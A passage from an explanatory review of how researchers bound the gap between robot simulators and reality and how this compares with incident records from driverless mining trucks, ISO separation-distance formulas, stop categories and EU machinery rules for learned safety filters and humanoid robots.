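Here $\varepsilon$ is an assumed limit on how much the real robot, and each simulator, can differ from the average of the simulators. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged. An error that all the simulators share, such as creeping contact, does not increase $v$. If the real robot can reach a next state that none of the simulators allows, $\varepsilon$ is infinite and the theorem gives no limit. The *SPiDR* poster fairly describes the disagreement as "a good heuristic".

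On six simulated tasks whose dynamics changed between training and testing, policies trained with the penalty stayed within budget, while those trained with ordinary domain randomisation exceeded it. One task was a racing car, trained in a model without tyre forces and tested in one that included them. Widening the randomised throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make the ordinary policies safe.

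The hardware tests consisted of five trials per policy on a remote-controlled racing car and ten on a Unitree Go1 robot dog. The car's cost depended on how hard it hit obstacles and whether it left the arena. The dog's cost was the number of steps on which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. The method kept both robots within budget. Ordinary randomisation met the budget in simulation but exceeded it on both robots. Training with a simulated budget of zero did not keep the car within budget either.

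This is good evidence that the penalty improves transfer, but much weaker evidence for the guarantee. The researchers choose $\lambda$ by starting with a large value and lowering it in trials on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the budget. These trials provide the information about the gap that simulation can't. The dog never fell, but for any one policy, ten trials without a fall still allow a fall rate of up to 26 per cent. The budget also limits only the average cost, so a policy could meet it and still occasionally fail badly.

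### Estimating the real conditions during use

The penalty in *SPiDR* stays fixed after training. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, derive a bound that can shrink as the robot collects data. A network condenses $N$ recent observations into a list of numbers $\hat z_N$ that describes the current conditions, and the policy takes this list as an input. If $z^*$ is the correct description, the policy's cost satisfies

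$$C \;\le\; d + L_c\;\mathbb{E}\big\|\hat z_N - z^*\big\| .$$

With a budget of 10, $L_c = 20$ and an average estimation error of 0.1, the cost could reach 12. Until the estimate improves, the policy compensates by giving more weight to the worst predicted outcomes.

Engineers never observe $z^*$ on the real robot, so Han and Feng use simulations to estimate how quickly the error should fall as $N$ grows. This estimate could be badly wrong for friction, because gentle driving adds observations but little information about grip. The theorem also requires the real conditions to lie within the range of the training simulators.

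Han and Feng tested the method only in simulation, on 64 new environments for each of two tasks. The table gives average costs and rewards.

| Method | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Navigation reward | Driving cost (limit 20) | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 35.9 | 83 | 21.6 | 405 |
| *SPiDR* | 11.2 | 43 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Han and Feng's method | 8.9 | 50 | 16.8 | 365 |

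The fixed penalty exceeded the navigation limit, but by far less than ordinary randomisation did. A penalty large enough for one set of changes can be too small for another.

### Bounding one model against another

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a simple mathematical model $f$ with a detailed simulator $\hat f$ that includes random noise $w$. They look for a function $\gamma_i$ of the state and command that limits the average difference in each component $i$ of the next state:

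$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_w \hat f_i(x,u,w) - f_i(x,u)\,\big| \;\le\; \gamma_i(x,u) .$$

The method samples the state space at closely spaced points. At each point, it runs the simulator repeatedly for each command and averages the results. An optimiser then finds the lowest function of a chosen form that lies above all the measured differences. Finally, the method adds allowances for the states between the sample points and for the limited number of repetitions.

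The test on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, used 1,000 repetitions. In the Gazebo simulator, a controller that relied on an earlier bound without randomness collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. With the new bound, it had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point. This is a clear improvement, but the theorem covers only the average outcome. The bound is also very loose. It allows an average position error of about 11 centimetres along each axis in a 10-millisecond step, during which the robot can drive only 1 centimetre.

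The method limits the model's error relative to the simulator, but the model's total error also includes the difference between the simulator and reality. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that this difference is small and leave measurements on real systems to future work. A model could match the simulator perfectly and still be wrong about a real robot because the simulator uses the wrong friction coefficient. Engineers could in principle run the procedure on a real robot instead, but they would have to repeat every command many times from every sampled state, including states next to obstacles.

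### Checking a new policy on old recordings

A company that already has a safe robot in service can use its recordings to check a new policy before the robot runs it. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, call their version of this test Dejavu. The new policy learns in simulation, while the old one keeps running on the real system. The test then weights the old policy's recorded costs by how likely the new policy would have been to choose the same commands:

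$$X = \sum_{t<H} \gamma^t \min(\rho_t,\rho_{\max})\,c_t, \qquad \rho_t = \prod_{i\le t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(u_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u_i\mid x_i)} .$$

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to produce a recorded sequence of commands, the resulting outcome counts double. The real dynamics affect both policies equally, so they cancel from the ratio of the two probabilities, and the calculation doesn't need a model of them. A poor simulator can waste data by producing bad policies, but it doesn't weaken the safety guarantee.

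To decide whether the average cost is below the limit, the test keeps a running score that works like a gambler's capital. It starts at 1 and changes after each recording by

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big) ,$$

where $Y_n$ is the weighted cost and $m$ the limit, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda_n$ is a stake chosen before seeing $Y_n$. Low costs increase the capital and high costs reduce it. If the true average is at or above the limit, the capital has at most a probability $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. Engineers can therefore check the score after every batch of recordings and approve the policy as soon as it gets there.

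A series of such tests would eventually approve an unsafe policy if each had the same error rate. The simplest solution is to give the tests a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on of a total error rate $\alpha$, so that the shares never add up to more than $\alpha$. Dejavu also adds a successful test's share to those of later tests. Tangri and Calliess set $\alpha$ to 7.5 per cent and allowed another 2.5 per cent for the possibility that the first policy was unsafe. The chance of ever deploying a policy whose average cost is above the limit is then at most 10 per cent, however many updates there are. Accidents can still happen under a policy whose average cost is acceptable, so the 10 per cent is not a limit on the chance of an accident.

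In the experiments, the "real" system was a second simulator with different settings. Across 20 repetitions of three tasks, Dejavu met its safety target and earned more reward than the other safe methods. *SPiDR* also stayed safe, but the researchers had to tune its penalty separately for each task. Dejavu needed a lot of data, averaging 9.6 million steps on the task that required the most, or about 53 hours at 50 steps a second.

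The proof assumes that the weights $\rho_t$ never exceed $\rho_{\max}$, which was about 2.7. Capping larger weights at $\rho_{\max}$ lowers the estimated cost, so an unsafe policy could pass. The researchers track a quantity that equals 1 if the assumption holds. It averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three tasks, so the proof did not strictly cover any of them.

The old policy must also sometimes choose the commands that the new one would. This condition is easier to meet for small changes to a policy that varies its commands at random than for changes to a safety filter, which typically computes one exact command for each state. If an engineer changes the filter's friction coefficient, the old recordings may contain no examples of the new braking commands.

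### When the floor, payload or controller changes

The table separates what each guarantee takes from the real machine from what it assumes.

| Guarantee | Measured on the real machine | Left to an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from $n$ clean trials | Failures | Later runs resemble the trials |
| Akella and colleagues; conformal calibration | Prediction errors | Later states, commands and conditions resemble the recorded ones |
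| Tangri and Calliess | Costs under the old policy | The dynamics stay fixed and the weights stay below their limit |
| Han and Feng | Recent motion | Conditions lie within the training range, and the estimation error falls as it does in simulation |
| *SPiDR* | Nothing in the theorem, though the researchers tune $\lambda$ on the robot | The distance between the simulators and reality |
| Sangeerth and colleagues | Nothing | The detailed simulator matches reality |

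Even a guarantee based on real measurements can fail when conditions change. Suppose engineers calibrate an empty delivery cart with 199 emergency stops from 4 metres per second, on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.7. The model predicts a stopping distance of 1.17 metres, and the calibrated error limit $\hat q$ is 10 centimetres. On a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.3, the cart needs 2.72 metres to stop, so the error is more than 15 times the limit. With a 50-kilogram load on the original floor, it needs 2 metres, an error of 83 centimetres. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that measurements of a four-legged robot's gap could be used to distinguish environments, so a single number may not cover all of them.

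A new controller can cause the same problem on the same floor. An error in the friction coefficient changes the stopping distance in proportion to the square of the speed. If that error accounts for the 10 centimetres at 4 metres per second, a controller that drives at 6 metres per second needs a margin of 22.5 centimetres. Adding a safety filter or changing its margin also changes the controller, because the robot then visits different states and brakes at different moments. SHIELD's probability bound has this weakness too, since its recordings came from walks without obstacles.

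*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans robot motions with a learned world model and calibrates its error limit on the expert demonstrations that trained the model. The researchers argue that the planned motions resemble the demonstrations closely enough. But a planner may choose motions that the experts never made, and a network usually predicts its training data better than new data. Both could make the limit too small. In the rope manipulation task, one of three, the chosen setting also lets up to 40 per cent of errors exceed the limit.

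Unfamiliar conditions can account for most of the allowed risk even when they are rare. If a limit holds for 99.5 per cent of stops on dry floors, but 5 per cent of real stops are on wet patches that nobody tested, the limit could hold for only 94.5 per cent of all stops, with almost all the failures on the wet patches. Engineers can recalibrate with the filter running after each change of payload or controller, but not for every floor. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a cart passes its test on at least 95 per cent of a company's floors, they would have to test it on 59 randomly chosen floors and see it pass on every one. Another 200 stops on a floor already tested would not reduce the number of floors needed.

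## Machines in use and the rules they must meet

Driverless mining trucks have run for more than a decade on dirt roads that become slippery whenever it rains, so their incident records are a good place to look for the effects of wrong friction estimates. In *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) analysed 53 short summaries of incidents involving these trucks in Western Australia between 2010 and 2021. In ten of the incidents, a truck lost traction on a wet road.

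### Wet roads and late responses

In 2017, an empty truck was driving down a 7-degree ramp at 47 kilometres per hour when its rear wheels began to slide. It slowed to 9 kilometres per hour, left its planned path, braked as hard as it could, and came to rest four seconds later against an earth bank. The initial investigation blamed overwatering of the ramp, and engineers who examined the truck's data concluded that the truck had "operated as designed". If it was still moving at about 9 kilometres per hour when the hard braking began, the friction coefficient during the slide averaged about 0.2 at most. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that emergency braking may not be the best response for a truck that is already sliding.

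Two of the ten incidents ended with one driverless truck hitting another. The trade magazine Fully Loaded published the regulator's account of the 2019 collision at BHP's Jimblebar mine, where an empty truck slid into the path of a loaded one during a sudden storm. BHP told the regulator that the storm had arrived too quickly for the company to apply its speed restrictions. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP’s Jimblebar hub* reports that the state's code of practice gave only general advice about suspending work in adverse weather. So slowing the trucks for low friction at this mine depended at least partly on people noticing the rain in time.

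Delay contributed to a collision in 2014, when a driverless truck turned across the path of a water cart driven by a person. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* lists the truck's speed of about 40 kilometres per hour and its response time among the direct causes. At that speed, every tenth of a second of delay adds 1.1 metres to the stopping distance. The report also describes an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The cart's driver didn't know that the truck was about to turn, so a faster response would have addressed only part of the problem.

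These incidents don't show that driverless trucks are more dangerous than trucks with drivers. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, compared 998 incidents at one mine and found rates of 866 per million hours for driverless trucks and 968 for trucks with drivers. The most common hazard was lack of awareness for trucks with drivers and the condition of the road for driverless trucks.

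The evidence about contact is weaker. A 2025 video shows a Unitree H1 humanoid hanging from a crane and thrashing until the whole apparatus falls, narrowly missing technicians. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, quotes the operator as saying that his team ran a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. That is plausible, because a policy trained to balance on the floor may respond badly when pushing with its feet has no effect. However, nobody had independently verified the video, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt.

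Racing teams face changing friction in every session. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) describes a 2024 contest in Abu Dhabi in which every session started on cold tyres, which grip less than warm ones. The principal of the Munich team told Autosport that a rival was faster on cold tyres because his own team's algorithms kept a safety margin. His remark explains the team's lower speed, but not the accident that later ended its duel with the rival.

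### What the reports leave out

None of the summaries that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote gives the friction coefficient or mass the truck's software used, or the stopping distance it predicted, and none lists a wrong payload as a cause. These omissions don't show whether the dynamics models were at fault. Most of the summaries are a few sentences long, and an investigator has little reason to record a model's prediction unless the reporting form requires it. The trucks may not have used learned models.

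The record shows that low grip and slow responses cause accidents with autonomous machines in ordinary use, but it can't show how often a wrong model was responsible. To find that out, investigators would have to compare the predicted and actual motion in the seconds before each incident, and also know how often the same model was wrong without causing an incident.

### Separation distance

Conventional machine safety relies on distance. Engineers place a sensor, such as a light curtain, far enough from a machine that the machine stops before a person can reach it. The international standard for this distance is ISO 13855. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the 2024 formula as

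$$S = K\,T + D_{DS} + Z .$$

$K$ is the speed at which a person approaches, 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching hand. If the distance calculated with 2,000 is more than 500 millimetres, engineers may recalculate it with 1,600, but it must still be at least 500 millimetres. $T$ is the total time from detection until the machine stops. $D_{DS}$ allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor, and $Z$ covers effects such as measurement uncertainty and fading brakes.

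Engineers can calculate $T$ for a new machine or measure it. If they measure it, they use the slowest of ten stops. With only ten stops, up to 26 per cent of later ones could take longer than the slowest, by the arithmetic of the previous section.

Suppose a robot arm takes at most 0.5 seconds to stop, 0.1 for the electronics and 0.4 for braking, and the two supplements total 150 millimetres. The sensor must be at least 1,600 × 0.5 + 150 = 950 millimetres away. Another 0.1 seconds of delay increases this to 1,110 millimetres. If a heavier load instead raises the arm's inertia by half and the brakes are no stronger, braking takes 0.6 seconds and the distance becomes 1,270 millimetres. Because load affects stopping this much, ISO 10218-1, the main standard for industrial robots, has long required manufacturers to state stopping times and distances for several speeds, loads and arm extensions.

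The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 also covers mobile machines that a person might approach from any direction, as BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024) notes. For these, the formula adds the distance the machine itself travels before it stops. Leaving out a term for machines that might still be speeding up, this is

$$S_M = v_0 T - \frac{d}{2}\,t_m^2 ,$$

where $v_0$ is the starting speed, $d$ the deceleration and $t_m$ the braking time. The table applies it to the delivery cart at 4 metres per second, before adding $D_{DS}$ and $Z$.

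| Condition | Time to stop | Cart travels | Person walks | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, friction 0.7, delay 0.1 s | 0.68 s | 1.57 m | 1.09 m | 2.66 m |
| The same with delay 0.2 s | 0.78 s | 1.97 m | 1.25 m | 3.22 m |
| The first case with a 50 kg load | 1.10 s | 2.40 m | 1.76 m | 4.16 m |
| The first case with friction 0.3 | 1.46 s | 3.12 m | 2.33 m | 5.45 m |

A longer stopping time increases the required distance in two ways, because both the cart and the person keep moving. According to Pilz's guide, the formula applies if the deceleration is known and constant, but a wet floor changes the deceleration. Conventional practice therefore also depends on a dynamics model, though a very simple one that engineers can check with a stopwatch and a tape measure.

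### Stops that the task controller can't block

A safety-rated function is one that engineers have designed and checked against a standard for dangerous faults. On a typical warehouse cart, a laser scanner detects a person and signals a separate safety controller, which has two channels that check each other. This controller brakes the cart and removes power from its motors. The task controller can request movement, but it can't cancel the stop, even if it runs a badly trained policy.

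Engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has stopped, while the safety system checks that the machine stays still.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, contains similar rules. Stop controls take priority over start controls, and the emergency stop must work in every operating mode. Protective devices must remain fully effective or trigger a stop. Once a machine has stopped normally, its control system must cut the power to the motors concerned. If the work requires the power to stay on, the system must monitor the stop and maintain it.

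### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting power makes a cart safer, but it can make a standing humanoid collapse. A stiff, uniform rod 1.8 metres tall, released from a 5-degree lean, takes about 1.3 seconds to hit the floor, and its top lands at about 7 metres per second. Someone walking towards it could cover 2 metres in that time. A real humanoid would probably fold at the knees and land differently, but it could still hit someone standing nearby. ISO 13855 excludes gravity falls from its scope (ISO, 2024), so it gives no separation distance for this danger.

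A controlled stop could make the robot kneel or sit before the power goes off. That works when a person approaches a robot that is working properly. If the balance controller has failed, or has overestimated the grip of a slippery floor, the stop depends on the same controller that caused the problem. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be stable enough not to fall, and forbids a power failure from creating a hazard. If current technology does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the regulation requires the design to come as close to it as possible.

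IEEE (2025) found that most older robot standards assume robots that are fixed in place or stable without active control. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO said that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, had reached the committee-draft stage by mid-2026. The draft covers balancing robots with legs or wheels in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out homes and robots whose movement a person controls continuously. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard may not be finished until mid-2028.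 Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages by April 2028, which could be slightly before the standard is finished.

The trade site Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes China as the only country with a complete national standard specifically for humanoids. The site contrasts this standard, which certifies the robot's intelligence, with the North American practice of certifying the workspace.

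### Learned safety components in EU law

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, as a Northern Ireland Assembly paper confirmed in August 2026. Until then, a 2006 directive remains in force. Under the new Regulation, software is a safety component if a company sells it separately to perform a safety function and the machine could run without it. The Regulation's list of examples includes components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

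A European Parliament summary lists these components among six categories that an outside body must assess. Another category covers machines with such systems built in, so a manufacturer can't avoid the assessment by supplying the filter as part of the robot.

It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose parameters stay fixed after training. On a plain reading, it does not, and the filter would be ordinary safety software. But a fixed network can be as wrong about friction as one that keeps learning, so this distinction doesn't match the technical risk very well.

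The Regulation also applies to filters that adapt during operation. Manufacturers must set the limits of each safety function in their risk assessment, and the machine must not change its own settings in ways that could create a hazard. A filter could probably still become more cautious after a wheel slips. To let it raise its friction estimate and allow the machine to drive faster, the manufacturer would have to show that a wrong estimate couldn't be dangerous.

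Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also allow recording of the data behind software-based safety decisions, and keep those data for a year. These logs could fill some of the gap in the incident reports. However, they are only for demonstrating compliance to authorities that give a reason for asking, and the Regulation doesn't explicitly require them to include predicted motion.

In July 2026 the European Union changed the law so that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* gives the official reason as avoiding overlap between the two laws. Until standards for the new requirements exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

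In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of Europe's trade unions. They imagine a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. They argue that standards can't provide protections that the law doesn't guarantee, and that the Commission should act well before 2028. Their concern about the content of the future rules is reasonable, but leaving machinery under the AI Act would not have brought the Act's high-risk rules into force sooner, because the same amendment sets 2 August 2028 as their starting date for the products the Act still covers.

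### Whether a learned filter should count

EU law thus leaves room for a learned filter to serve as a safety function. One argument for allowing this is that people will rely on a filter that usually works, whatever its legal status. In one of the mining incidents, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres from a driverless truck that had braked for it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop. If people will depend on a filter anyway, it is better for an outside assessor to examine it than for its manufacturer to call it an optional extra. A learned filter may also protect people where a simple stop can't, as with a humanoid robot that has to keep balancing.

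The first objection to a learned safety filter is that its reliability is hard to prove. Safety functions on industrial robots commonly have to meet performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this from operating records alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or four months of continuous work by 1,000 carts, with no relevant change in floors, loads or software. The limit formally concerns random hardware faults. Assessors check how developers specified, wrote and tested software, but they can't look up the friction coefficient that a neural network has learned. The filter may also make the same errors as the policy it supervises if both learned from the same simulator.

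The case against relying on a learned filter for safety is stronger for wheeled carts and fixed arms, because they can use an independent stop. Engineers can set the distance at which it triggers for the heaviest load and most slippery floor they allow, and use the filter only to slow the machine earlier. They then can't use the filter to justify a shorter distance or a higher speed. The filter still needs testing as an extra layer, because a filter that changes steering can cause accidents, as the kinematic filter did in Vamsi and colleagues' racing trials.

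Balancing robots cannot be stopped as simply, so even a filter described as "extra" may be the only thing keeping the robot upright near a person. Until manufacturers can show that the filter works on the floors and with the loads the robot will encounter, it is safer to keep people farther away than the robot could fall or slide.
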